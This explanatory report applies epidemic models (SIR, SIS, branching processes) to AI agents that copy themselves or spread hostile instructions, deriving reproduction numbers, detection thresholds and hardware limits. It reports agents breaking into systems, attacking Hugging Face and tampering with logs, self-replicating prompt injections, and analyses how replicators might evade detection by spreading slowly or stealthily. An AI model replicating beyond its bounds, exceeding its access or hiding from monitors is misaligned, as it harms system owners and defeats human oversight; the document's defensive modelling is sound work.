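# Modeling the spread of self-propagating AI agents with epidemic and network models

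## What are self-propagating AI agents, and why model their spread as an epidemic?

A self-propagating AI agent is an AI system that can start further working copies of itself, or pass its instructions on to other AI systems, without a person's help. Security researchers worry about such systems for much the same reason they worry about computer worms. Every copy can make more copies, so a small release can grow into a large problem, and whoever released the original may be unable to stop the rest. Epidemiologists have studied this kind of growth for about a century. They ask whether each case leads, on average, to more or fewer than one new case, and the same question applies almost unchanged to software.

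A large language model is a program that predicts text. Nearly all of its ability is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. A secret key sent with each request identifies the customer who is paying. Other companies publish their weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run these open-weight models, and the developers can't switch them off.

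An AI agent is a model together with the software that lets it act. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a core that reasons over what it observes, a memory, and a set of tools for working on other machines. A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine across a network. A replicator is an agent that can set up working copies of itself, each able to do the same. A host is any machine, account, or other running agent that a replicator can take over or use.

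### Three routes of spread

In weight-carrying spread, the model's weights end up on the new host, and the model runs there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication more strictly, requiring the agent to deploy a complete, functional replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, without human supervision. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, point out that a worm could either carry its weights along or download them again from a public hub. The worm that Guan and colleagues built runs on an open-weight model. When it captures a machine with a GPU (the kind of chip that runs these models well), it installs a local copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker devices send their queries to that machine.

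Instruction-borne spread copies text, not model weights, between agents that other people are already running. An agent reads an email, file or shared note containing hidden instructions and follows them, including one to pass the text on. OpenAI found examples using GPT-Red, its internal system for attacking its own models. Cross (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that agents in simulated environments copied the hostile text into their own emails and files. This kind of spread needs hardly any hardware of its own because it uses models the victims already pay for.

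In the remaining route, rented or stolen access, an agent gets money, a cloud account or somebody's API key and uses it to run more copies of itself. With a stolen key, the agent doesn't have to move the model weights, because the new copy's controlling software can run on a cheap server while the vendor's machines run the model. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the RepliBench test suite in 2025, split autonomous replication into obtaining resources, smuggling out model weights, replicating onto computing hardware and persisting there. This route starts with obtaining resources, and it is vulnerable because a vendor can cancel a key or close an account. Guan and colleagues stress that their worm, by contrast, uses no vendor's service that anyone could monitor or revoke.

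An agent can combine these routes. It might rent a server with stolen money and then load an open-weight model onto it, which is weight-carrying spread that begins with a purchase. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) covers stolen API keys, open-weight models on hacked computers, a laboratory's own weights moved to outside servers, and the recruitment of running agents with a single growth equation, which works only because Crawley and Tanaka are careful about what they count.

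### What counts as one unit

Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems, not machines, processes or API calls. Copying weights, acquiring computing power or restarting a system increases the population only if it produces one more active system that can help to add others. A controller with several internal subagents counts as one unit if together they act as one system.

The growth calculation depends on what counts as a unit. A weight file on a disk produces no descendants, and neither does a copy that starts up but fails at the first step of setting up another. If these were counted as units, a population could seem to be growing even though its second generation could not reproduce.

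The number of hosts can be larger or smaller than the number of units. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that Zhou and Freeman's team ran one 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, producing 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Those 15 hosts made up at most one unit, while a powerful server might hold several. The gap was smaller in Guan and colleagues' laboratory tests, where their worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 of the 33 hosts on a network but replicated to only 20.4. Counting each captured machine as a new unit would therefore overcount by about 13%.

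The weak devices in that experiment are harder to count. Each runs an agent process that looks for further targets, so it seems each should be counted. But several of them may depend on one GPU machine for their reasoning. If a defender cleans that machine, all of them presumably become inactive at the same time until they find another. The simplest epidemic models don't account for such simultaneous losses.

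### What has happened outside laboratories

No weight-carrying replicator had been publicly reported outside a laboratory by early December 2026. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," Zhou and Freeman wrote in October. Their end-to-end replications came from simplified tests on emulated devices whose debugging port required no password, and they treat the results as an upper bound.

The evidence for spread through instructions is less clear. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) described a publicly available add-on for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. The add-on contained instructions meant to turn the agent into a distribution channel, and VirusTotal classed it as a "semantic worm". This shows that someone wrote such a worm and put it where agents could find it, but a chain of agents infecting one another would be much stronger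 evidence. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform* (2026) records that attackers also uploaded hundreds of other malicious add-ons to OpenClaw's marketplace, but in that case people, rather than agents, spread them.

A month later, an attacker compromised a software package called cline so that it installed OpenClaw, with full access, on about 4,000 users' machines. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, called this the first real hint of an AI agent worm, though not quite one yet. It fell short because a single package reached all of them, and unless the agents it installed went on to infect other machines, their own reproduction number was zero.

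Of these cases, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 depends most on how self-propagation is defined. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a hard cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them, in separate sandboxes, used an unsanctioned message board. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent whose computing budget was running out handed its accumulated work to a fresh successor. None of this is self-copying, since OpenAI had started the agents itself, but Crawley and Tanaka cite it as an example of growth by recruiting systems that are already running. On their definition, the population of cooperating agents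 grew, inside a pool that OpenAI was paying for. A stricter definition requires each recruit to be able to recruit others, and whether the incident meets it depends on who recruited whom, which can't be determined from the headcounts alone.

There is also no confirmed case of agents stealing access in order to replicate. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had gained unauthorized access to the production systems of three organizations, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026). But a break-in is only one step of replication, and further steps are needed to produce a new unit.

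### The two basic models

The standard starting point in epidemiology is the SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It sorts a population into susceptible, infected and removed groups. According to the NetLogo Models Library, a teaching collection of simulations, the model assumes a closed population, even mixing (everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else), no dormant period and no mutation.

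For replicators, let N be the number of hosts, S the number still susceptible, I the number with an active unit (one unit per host, to keep things simple) and Z the number out of play, because an owner has patched or disconnected them. Textbooks usually write R for the removed, but that letter has to serve for the reproduction number. Two rates drive everything. The transmission rate β is the number of new units that one unit produces per day while every host is still available. The removal rate γ is the daily rate at which units are lost, for whatever reason. Then:

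dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dZ/dt = γI

The factor S/N is the share of attempts that reach a host that can still be taken over. As these hosts run out, new units appear more slowly.

Sometimes a cleaned host is as vulnerable as before. An agent that an operator has reset, with nothing else changed, will read the same hostile email in the same way. The SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible) covers this by sending cleaned hosts straight back:

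dS/dt = −βSI/N + γI

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

At the start, nearly every host is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and both models reduce to dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The solution is exponential, I(t) = I(0)e^((β − γ)t), with an early growth rate of β − γ and a doubling time of ln 2/(β − γ).

The basic reproduction number R0 comes from the same two rates. If units disappear at rate γ, a unit lasts 1/γ days on average. It makes β new ones per day. Over its whole life it therefore makes

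R0 = β/γ

new units, and growth is positive exactly when R0 is above 1. (The NetLogo version reads βS(0)/γ, because β there is a rate per pair of individuals. The quantity is the same.)

Later on the two models part ways. In SIR the outbreak turns once the susceptible share falls to 1/R0, after which it burns out. In SIS it settles. Set dI/dt to zero with S = N − I, and the infected share at equilibrium is

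I/N = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 1/R0.

In this illustrative example, 10 units start among 10,000 hosts, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 per day. A unit lasts 5 days on average and makes half a unit a day, so R0 = 2.5. The growth rate is 0.3 per day, and the doubling time is 0.693/0.3, or about 2.3 days. After a week there are 10 × e^2.1, or about 82 units. After two weeks the exponential formula gives 667, but the full SIS equation gives about 600 because some attempts hit occupied hosts. The SIS population levels off at 60% of hosts, or 6,000 units. In SIR, the same rates produce a peak of roughly 2,300 units, followed by a decline to zero. By then, about 89% of the hosts have been infected.

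If defenders triple the removal rate to 0.6, R0 falls to 0.83, the growth rate becomes −0.1 per day and the population halves about once a week. The ten original units still produce around fifty more before the line ends, so a reproduction number below 1 limits the damage but doesn't prevent every new case. The equations describe averages, and when numbers are this small, a line with R0 above 1 can also die out by chance.

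Doubling time alone is a poor guide to R0 and to how hard containment would be. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap household devices to have a doubling time of days. If, for illustration, it were initially three days, β − γ would be about 0.23 per day. That fits β = 0.25 and γ = 0.02, where R0 is 12.5, but it also fits β = 1.23 and γ = 1, where R0 is only 1.23. Defenders would have to raise the removal rate γ more than twelvefold to stop the first population, but only by about a quarter to stop the second.

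The words "over its whole life" in the definition also matter, because counting infections over a shorter period gives the wrong equilibrium. *AgentWorm* (2026), which applies the SIS model to instruction-borne spread, gives an R0 of 2.00 for the most resistant model it tested, but that figure counts only the infections one agent causes in a single cycle of interaction. Putting 2.00 into the formula above gives half of all agents infected at equilibrium, while the paper puts the equilibrium near 95%. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, each agent causes 21 to 32 infections over the whole time it stays infected, by the paper's estimate, and 1 − 1/21 is about 95%.

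### From computer viruses to AI agents

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied this mathematics to computer viruses in *Directed-Graph Epidemiological Models of Computer Viruses* (1991). They dropped the assumption of even mixing and represented each computer as a point on a graph, with an arrow to every computer it could infect. The arrows have a direction because one office may give programs to another and never receive any back. Infection spread along the arrows at one rate, machines were cured at another, and cured machines could be reinfected, which makes this an SIS model on a network. They found that an imperfect defense can still prevent a widespread epidemic, as long as the infection rate stays below a critical threshold. Epidemic models appeal to defenders mainly for this reason, since a defender can fail to protect many individual machines and still contain the outbreak.

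The idea fit the data reasonably well. The follow-up, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), drew on virus incidents in a large, stable sample of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold. Those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which the study attributed to people exchanging software mostly within local circles. Kephart, White and Chess concluded in *Computers and epidemiology* (1993) that viruses were far rarer than many people had claimed. In *Computer Viruses* (1995), the same three complained that technical accounts usually stuck to the microscopic details of individual viruses, which they considered useful but limited. Tests of AI agents now have a similar limitation. A test can show that an agent is able to copy itself once, but not whether a population of such agents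 would grow.

Several groups studied AI agents at the population level in 2026. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tracks sessions, meaning single running instances of a model, rather than machines. One session of a model can be infected while another is healthy, and a session can become susceptible again after an operator resets it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) estimates reproduction numbers (R) from experiments in which agents infect one another. In those experiments, R drops below 1 as the uninfected agents run out, as the S/N factor predicts.

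Crawley and Tanaka instead start from ecology, modeling additions to a population and losses from it, but their simplest case is the same equation. If an attempt to add units takes τ days, succeeds with probability q and adds κ units on average when it succeeds, and a fraction m of existing units is lost in that time, then β = κq/τ, γ = m/τ and R0 = κq/m. With illustrative values of κ = 2 and m = 0.2, independent agents multiply only if more than one attempt in ten succeeds.

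### Where the analogy strains

Earlier worms carried a fixed set of exploits, so a patched machine was immune and belonged in SIR's removed group. Guan and colleagues' worm exploited three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training had ended, using security advisories it took in while running. When an agent can look for another way in, a patch closes one path but may leave the host susceptible, which favors an SIS model. The choice of model can affect conclusions about spread. Some physicists had concluded that a computer virus could spread widely even at very low levels of infection. A researcher named Lloyd replied, eWeek reported, that their model allowed a cleaned machine to catch the virus again and continue spreading it.

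Cooperation is a more serious problem for the basic models, in which β does not depend on population size. If agents pool their discoveries, a large group may succeed at break-ins that a small group could not, and β rises with the population. A reproduction number below 1 in a small test would then not guarantee one below 1 in a larger deployment. This possibility is hard to dismiss because agents in the Hugging Face incident shared discoveries and coordinated an attack.

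Agents may also hide, which lowers γ. According to Greenblatt, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs. As a sensible precaution, Guan and colleagues gave their worm no way to cover its tracks, so their experiments can't show how long a stealthy version would last.

Other differences work against the replicator. A virus particle is tiny, but a capable model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. Watkins, an expert cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, argues that moving that much data across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Smaller models are easier to move, but they make mistakes. Saxton ran one from a 768 MB file on a cheap home computer, and it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist and wasn't on its list of permitted devices. Zhou and Freeman found that models of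 up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the separate steps of replication but make mistakes when combining them. They expect small models to overcome this problem soon, so any estimate of β for these models will probably become outdated quickly.

Defenders also adapt. A constant γ is a fair description of the first days of an outbreak, before anyone has noticed it. After that, owners patch and disconnect machines, vendors cancel keys, and developers can train later models to refuse to pass hostile text along, which is the response OpenAI has announced to its own findings. Both rates then change during the outbreak, so an R0 estimated in the first week may be inaccurate by the third.

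## How is a reproduction number derived for a replicating agent, and how does detection lower it?

Splitting the rates β and γ into their parts shows what detection can do. Each unit makes *a* attempts per day to set up another unit, and a share *q* of them succeed, so β = *aq*. Units disappear at the ordinary loss rate μ, which covers crashes, expired credentials, spent budgets and owners who switch a machine off for their own reasons. Defenders find and remove units at the detection rate δ, so γ = μ + δ.

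With constant rates, the earlier formula β/γ becomes

R = aq/(μ + δ).

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* uses the same structure for spread through instructions. Its R0 is the number of times a compromised session passes its state to another session before it recovers or is contained, multiplied by the probability that the recipient adopts the harmful plan.

Suppose, for illustration, that a unit makes two replication attempts per day, succeeds in one out of twenty, and lasts 14 days on average when nobody is looking for it. It makes 0.1 new units per day and 1.4 over its life, so R is 1.4. If defenders find units at a rate of 0.05 per day, they would take 20 days on average to find a unit that nothing else ended first. The unit's expected life then falls from 14 days to 8.2, R falls to 0.82, and the population shrinks.

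In this example, defenders find δ/(μ + δ), or 41%, of the units, and the other 59% end on their own. This is enough to bring R below 1 because R equals R0 times the share of units that escape detection. Defenders therefore have to find more than 1 − 1/R0 of all units, which is 29% here and would be 92% if R0 were 12.5.

Defenders can also set the target from the growth rate. Constant detection lowers the growth rate by exactly δ, so δ must be higher than the growth rate without detection. The illustrative population grows by 0.029 per day without detection (it doubles in about 24 days), so the average wait for detection has to be under 35 days. The two populations described earlier, which both doubled every three days, both need an added detection rate of 0.23 per day, or an average wait of just over four days. But the share of units defenders must find to meet that target rises with R0.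 They find 92% of units where R0 is 12.5 and only 19% where R0 is 1.23, since most units in the latter population vanish quickly anyway.

The value of R0 depends on how gains and losses are counted, although the threshold doesn't. *The Failure of R0* illustrates this by adding the same term to both the gains and the losses in an epidemic equation. The epidemic is unchanged, but the standard method now gives a different R0. If the illustrative unit restarts every other day, on average, and an analyst counts each restart as one unit lost and one gained, R0 drops from 1.4 to 1.05. The analyst might then conclude that finding 5% of the agents would be enough to stop the spread. Crawley and Tanaka avoid this mistake by not counting restarts as additions.

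### The set-up stage

A new copy usually can't spread right away. It may have to download weights, install software and check that the model runs. Let copies finish this stage at rate σ, so that set-up takes 1/σ days on average, and suppose they face the same losses during set-up as afterwards. Whether a copy ever becomes a working unit is then a race between σ and μ + δ. It wins with probability σ/(σ + μ + δ), and the formula becomes

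R = [σ/(σ + μ + δ)] × [aq/(μ + δ)].

Epidemiologists treat the latent stage of a disease, between infection and infectiousness, the same way. *A Caputo fractional-order SEIHRD model for Ebola*, for example, multiplies the transmission rate and the average infectious time by the chance of surviving the latent stage. For replicators, q now has to mean the chance of reaching set-up, because set-up has its own factor. An evaluator who measured q as the chance of producing a fully working copy and also applied the set-up factor would count set-up failures twice.

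With an illustrative set-up time of two days (σ = 0.5), the factor is 0.875 without detection and 0.80 with it. R therefore falls from 1.4 to about 1.2 without detection, and from 0.82 to 0.66 with it. Set-up time has a larger effect on speed, increasing the doubling time without detection from 24 days to about 50. It also halves the detection rate that defenders need.

Set-up may also be the easiest time to catch a copy, because downloading a large model creates a lot of traffic. If defenders find copies at a rate of 0.5 per day during set-up and never afterwards, R is 0.65, about as low as with a rate of 0.05 per day throughout. Defenders mostly lack this option against instruction-borne spread, which needs little set-up.

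### Why timing matters as well as the rate

In the earlier example without a set-up stage, defenders take 20 days on average to find a unit, and R is 0.82. If they instead found every surviving unit on exactly its twentieth day, the average wait would be the same, but R would be 1.06 and the population would grow. Only 24% of units are still active by day 20, and the rest have already ended on their own after making all their copies. When detection times vary, defenders catch some units in their first few days and find 41% overall.

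To handle such cases, let β(τ) be the number of new units that a unit is expected to produce per day at age τ, allowing for ordinary losses, and let F(τ) be the chance that defenders haven't found it by then. *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* gives the reproduction number with diagnosis as

R = ∫ β(τ)F(τ) dτ,

taken over all ages. Early detection matters most, because it removes everything the unit would have produced later.

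Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, reduced this problem to two numbers. One is R0. The other, which they call θ, is the share of transmission that happens before a person shows symptoms, or without any symptoms at all. If health workers isolate people as soon as symptoms appear, and isolation prevents a fraction ε of the transmission that would have followed, then

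R = R0(1 − ε + εθ).

With perfect isolation this is θR0. Isolation can therefore stop the outbreak only if θ is below 1/R0, meaning that each case infects fewer than one person, on average, before anyone can recognize it. The condition doesn't depend on how symptoms or infectiousness are distributed over time.

They estimated both numbers for four infections:

| Infection | R0 | Transmission before or without symptoms (θ) | Prospects for control |
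|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong | under 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | Needs contact tracing as well |
| Pandemic influenza | under 21 | 30–50% | Very difficult, even with 90% isolation and tracing |
| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | Neither measure would have done much early on |

HIV spreads less readily than smallpox in these estimates but is harder to control by isolation. Using values within the estimated ranges, perfect isolation lowers R from 2 to 1.6 for HIV (θ = 0.8) and from 5 to 0.5 for smallpox (θ = 0.1). Later work on COVID-19 supports the argument about timing. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that SARS was far easier to control than COVID-19 because people with SARS developed symptoms before they became infectious.

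For a replicator, a symptom is anything that lets a defender recognize a unit, such as an unusual download, a login from the wrong country or an unexpected bill. θ is then the share of a unit's copying that happens before the defender removes it. If an alert sits in a queue for a week, the copying done that week counts toward θ. With detection on day 20, θ is 76%, just above the 71% limit for containment at an R0 of 1.4. Defenders would have had to act by about day 17 to stay within that limit.

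Units that copy themselves early are much harder to stop. If units with the same R0 of 1.4 do all their copying at a steady rate in their first two days, detection at 0.05 per day lowers R only to 1.33. Getting R below 1 requires a detection rate of about 0.36 per day, more than twelve times the rate needed when copying was spread over the unit's life. Even a perfect search on day three would not reduce R, because all the copying would already have happened (θ = 100%).

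The routes of spread probably differ a good deal in θ, although nobody has published field data on how soon defenders notice replicators. An agent that copies its own weights may set off an alarm before the copying finishes. One that uses a stolen API key may go unnoticed until the key's owner sees the bill. An agent that reads a hostile email and forwards it within the same task has spread it before anyone could react, so its θ is closer to that of HIV than of SARS. For that kind of spread, preventing the agent from complying with the email (lowering q) looks more promising than cleaning up afterwards.

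Defenders can also trace contacts. When they find one unit, its logs may show which hosts it copied itself to, and they can remove those copies before they trigger an alarm. Fraser and colleagues found that tracing could reduce transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was more than 90% effective, but made no difference when θ was very high. They also found that their simple equations overestimated the effect of tracing, sometimes substantially, when isolation was incomplete. The equations treated isolating a case and tracing its contacts as independent events, but a case's contacts can be traced only after the case is found. The same limit applies to replicators, because defenders can't use the logs of a unit they haven't detected.

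### Outbreaks that die out by chance

An R0 above 1 does not guarantee that a single release will cause an outbreak, because the first agent may disappear before it has made a copy. *AgentWorm* states that any R0 above 1 "guarantees a self-sustaining exponential outbreak," which holds for the averages in its equations but not for a single release. Brauer (2017) explains in *Mathematical epidemiology* that the standard equations are therefore unsuitable for the start of an outbreak, and that a branching process, which follows each case's descendants separately, should be used instead.

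With constant rates the calculation is short. Let z be the probability that a line starting from one unit eventually dies out. The next thing that happens to the unit is either its removal, with probability γ/(β + γ), or the production of a second unit, with probability β/(β + γ). If it makes a copy, there are two units, and both of their lines have to die out. So

z = γ/(β + γ) + [β/(β + γ)]z².

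The solutions are z = 1 and z = γ/β, which is 1/R. When R is above 1, the probability that a line dies out is the smaller solution, 1/R, so a line with an R of 1.4 dies out 71% of the time.

A major epidemic is much more likely to start from several seeds than from one. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) gives the probability of a major epidemic from n independent seeds as 1 − (1/R0)^n. At an R of 1.4, ten independent seeds all die out only about 3.5% of the time. The formula doesn't apply to ten units running on one stolen account, which aren't independent because closing the account would remove all of them at once.

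Outbreaks tend to be either very small or very large. In a simulated population of 1,000 with an R0 of 2, Thompson and colleagues found that virtually every outbreak infected either 20 or fewer hosts or between 700 and 860, so almost none were close to the average size. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* finds a similar pattern for bird flu in people. More than three-quarters of its simulated outbreaks without controls stayed below ten cases, but at an R0 of 1.1 the largest reached 5,705 and the average was 41. Tracing and self-isolation brought the average below ten.

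A failed outbreak is therefore weak evidence of safety. If three single units escaped on separate occasions, all three lines would die out 36% of the time even with an R of 1.4.

The 1/R formula assumes constant rates, under which some units last hours and others last months. If every unit in the example lasted exactly 14 days, a single line would die out only 49% of the time. Greater variation between units makes early extinction more likely, as does a set-up stage. With the two-day set-up and no detection, R is about 1.2, and a line that starts from a working unit dies out 82% of the time. For a seed still in set-up, the corresponding formula in *Modelling the Transmission Dynamics of Tuberculosis in the Ashanti Region of Ghana* is the chance of being lost in the latent stage, plus the chance of surviving it times 1/R0, which gives 84%.

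The word "guarantees" in *AgentWorm* is nearly accurate at the paper's baseline cleaning rate, where R is 21 to 32 and the formula gives a single seed only a 3–5% chance of dying out. If operators clean half of all infected agents each cycle, the paper finds that 37–58% of agents would still be infected at equilibrium. But the same rates imply an R of about 1.6 to 2.4, so an outbreak from a single seed would die out before reaching that equilibrium roughly 40–60% of the time. To push R below 1, operators would have to clean between 67% and 81% of infected agents every cycle, depending on the model, which would be difficult because they may not know that their agents are infected.

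Even when R is below 1, unauthorized agents can persist if new seeds keep arriving. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, considers a company that allows its agents to copy themselves, where a small fraction of the copies start spawning outside the authorized environment. Monitoring removes these fast enough that every unauthorized line dies out, but the expected number of unauthorized agents can still grow without limit because the authorized population keeps growing and producing more of them. In the illustrative case with an R of 0.82, one new seed per day would sustain about 47 active units indefinitely. Doubling the supply of seeds would double that number, so defenders have to reduce the supply as well as R.

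### When detection changes during an outbreak

So far δ has been constant. Suppose instead that ten units with an R of 1.4 spread for 60 days before defenders begin to find them at a rate of 0.05 per day. By then there are about 56 units, and detection takes 80 days to bring the number back to ten.

Defenders can learn to isolate cases faster during an outbreak. Fraser and colleagues report that the delay between symptoms and isolation shortened during the SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, although it remained at two days or more. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* found that isolation also improved early in the COVID-19 pandemic. This probably lowered the reproduction number and meant that a larger share of the remaining transmission came from people with few symptoms. Similarly, as defenders get better at spotting a replicator's obvious units,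 the ones they don't recognize should account for a larger share of the spread, and further improvement should be harder.

Detection may also increase as the population grows. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a unit's risk of loss doesn't depend on population size, but they suggest letting it rise with size, since a larger population may attract more attention. If it does, growth stops once δ reaches β − μ, and the population would level off well before it ran out of hosts.

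Changing detection can backfire too. Cadotte shows that a population can grow under two alternating sets of rules even though either set alone would eliminate it. For example, suppose there are two groups of machines, A and B. Under one rule, each unit in group A makes two copies in group B, and units in group B make none. The other rule is the reverse. If either rule stays in place, the population is gone within two generations. If the rules switch every generation, starting with units in the group that can copy, the population doubles each time. Real defenses wouldn't alternate so perfectly, but a security team that moves its attention back and forth between cloud accounts and office computers could produce a milder version of the problem.

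Units may also become harder to detect. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) predicts that AI will help worms evade detection and persist while defenders respond. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which are better at evading detection will outcompete the others. This can happen even if no unit becomes stealthier during its life. Suppose 1,000 units each make 0.1 new units per day. Defenders find 990 of them at a rate of 0.05 per day and the other ten at 0.01 per day, and copies inherit their parent's detection rate. R is 0.82 for the first group and 1.23 for the second. The total falls to around 170 over about four months before it starts to rise, so for most of that period defenders counting units could reasonably think they were winning.

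This argument depends on inherited differences, whose size is unclear. Copies of one model with the same instructions may all be about equally easy to find. They could diverge if each copy revised the notes and instructions it passed on, which is the case Cadotte considers. Evidence of such evolution would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants, and there is no such evidence yet from any deployed population of AI agents. Laboratory tests have only begun to include any form of removal. In one scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an automated process periodically scales down the agents' services, but it doesn't learn as a defender could.

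Attempts to spread are among the things most likely to expose a unit, so a unit that makes fewer of them is usually harder to find but also produces fewer copies. In the running example, halving the number of attempts to one per day gives an R of at most 0.7, so ordinary losses are enough to make the population die out even if defenders never find a single unit. A unit that would last a year undisturbed could slow down and still spread, since its R0 at one attempt per day would be about 18. Routine practices such as rebuilding machines and letting credentials expire therefore limit how much a replicator can gain by spreading slowly, whether or not anyone suspects it is there.

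Speed has limits of its own if detection is tied to the attempts themselves. Let each attempt carry a probability d of leading defenders to the unit, so that δ = da. Then

R = aq/(μ + da),

which stays below q/d however large a becomes. If 5% of attempts succeed and at least 5% give the unit away, R is below 1 at any speed. If only 2.5% give it away, R is 0.82 at two attempts per day but 1.56 at ten. Periodic scans are weaker in this respect, because their detection rate doesn't rise when a unit works faster, and doubling the number of attempts simply doubles R.

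Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh (2015), in *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics*, studied the trade-off between spread and stealth from the attacker's side. In their model, one variant of the malware spreads but its communications make it visible, while a passive variant does damage without spreading. The attacker does best by favoring spread up to a certain time and stealth after that. The model assumes that the attacker centrally controls the mix of variants, which may not hold for autonomous agents, but the result suggests that a fall in alarms is not clear evidence of recovery. It could mean that defenders have removed most of the units, or that the units have stopped copying themselves and are still at work.

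## How does a shortage of computing hardware limit spread?

Earlier computer worms were small enough to run on almost any machine they could break into. A replicator that carries its own model weights can run on fewer machines, because each copy has to run a large model and most cheap devices can't do that on their own. Hardware therefore limits both how many copies can exist and how quickly each one can make another.

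### What a replicator needs from a host

Whether a computer can run a model usually depends on its memory. The weights take up roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, so 26 billion parameters need 52 GB at 16 bits each. Quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely, cuts this to 13 GB at four bits. The host also needs memory for the text the model is processing and for its ordinary software. Saxton ran into this limit on a home computer with 4 GB of memory. A 1-billion-parameter model ran without trouble, but the 4-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 GB and the computer had only 3 GB free.

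Processing speed limits how fast the agent can act, because the agent writes commands and reads the results token by token. Saxton's small model wrote about 13 tokens a second and read about 37.

Storage and bandwidth matter mainly during set-up, when the device has to download and store the model's weights. At 20 megabits per second, for example, a 13 GB file takes about an hour and a half to download. After that, uptime matters. If a household unplugs its TV box every night, the model stops each time, and the unit is lost unless it can restart by itself.

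A single powerful machine can meet all these needs. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a 27-billion-parameter model replicated in 33% of attempts on one A100 data-center GPU. Guan and colleagues' worm let weak devices send queries to captured GPU machines, which makes those machines the scarce resource.

### How hardware enters the model

A shortage of hosts works through the factor S/N, the share of hosts still available. Let N count only the reachable hosts that can help to run the model, and let each unit occupy h of them. When there are I units, they fill hI hosts, and the reproduction number at that point is

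R = R0(1 − hI/N).

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 150,000 suitable boxes, each unit needs 15 of them, and R0 is 4. The pool then has room for 10,000 units. With 100 units running, 99% of the boxes are still free and R is 3.96, so the shortage hardly slows the start of the outbreak. R falls to 1 only when units occupy three-quarters of the boxes. If units can recapture boxes that defenders have cleaned, the population levels off there, at 7,500 units.

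Unsuitable devices slow early spread because an agent may waste attempts on them. If only one reachable device in ten has enough memory and the agent can't tell which, the success rate q and R both fall by a factor of ten. An agent that checks a device's memory first avoids most of that loss.

Slow hardware works through the generation interval, the time between a unit's start and the start of the units it produces. Suppose each copy takes a fixed time T, and let p be the probability that a unit survives that long. It completes a first copy with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, so

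R = p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p).

This is above 1 exactly when p is above one-half, so a replicator spreads only if a unit is more likely than not to finish a copy before it fails. With a constant loss rate γ, p is e^(−γT), so the copying time T must be shorter than ln 2/γ. The earlier formula, β/γ, allows growth up to a longer copying time, 1/γ, because it assumes that some copies finish early by chance.

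Hosts differ greatly in speed. Zhou and Freeman got 0.39 tokens a second from 15 TV boxes. At that rate, an agent that has to write an illustrative 50,000 tokens to make one copy needs about 36 hours. At the 13 tokens a second on Saxton's computer, it would need a little over an hour, although a 1-billion-parameter model would probably fail at the task. A data-center GPU writing an illustrative 30 tokens a second would finish in 28 minutes. If defenders take two days to act on an alert, a unit on that GPU could make about 100 copies before they act, while a unit on TV boxes could make one. These estimates leave out the time the agent spends reading, which would make each copy take longer.

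### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study for Anthropic tested separate parts of the problem with different models. The TV-box experiment tested whether a fairly capable model could run on cheap hardware. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, and no single box could hold the 26-billion-parameter model. The researchers quantized the models and split the work into "shards" that ran on separate devices, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026). The model ran, but one token took more than two and a half seconds, even though the model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, was well suited to slow hardware. It uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token,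 although all 26 billion have to be in memory.

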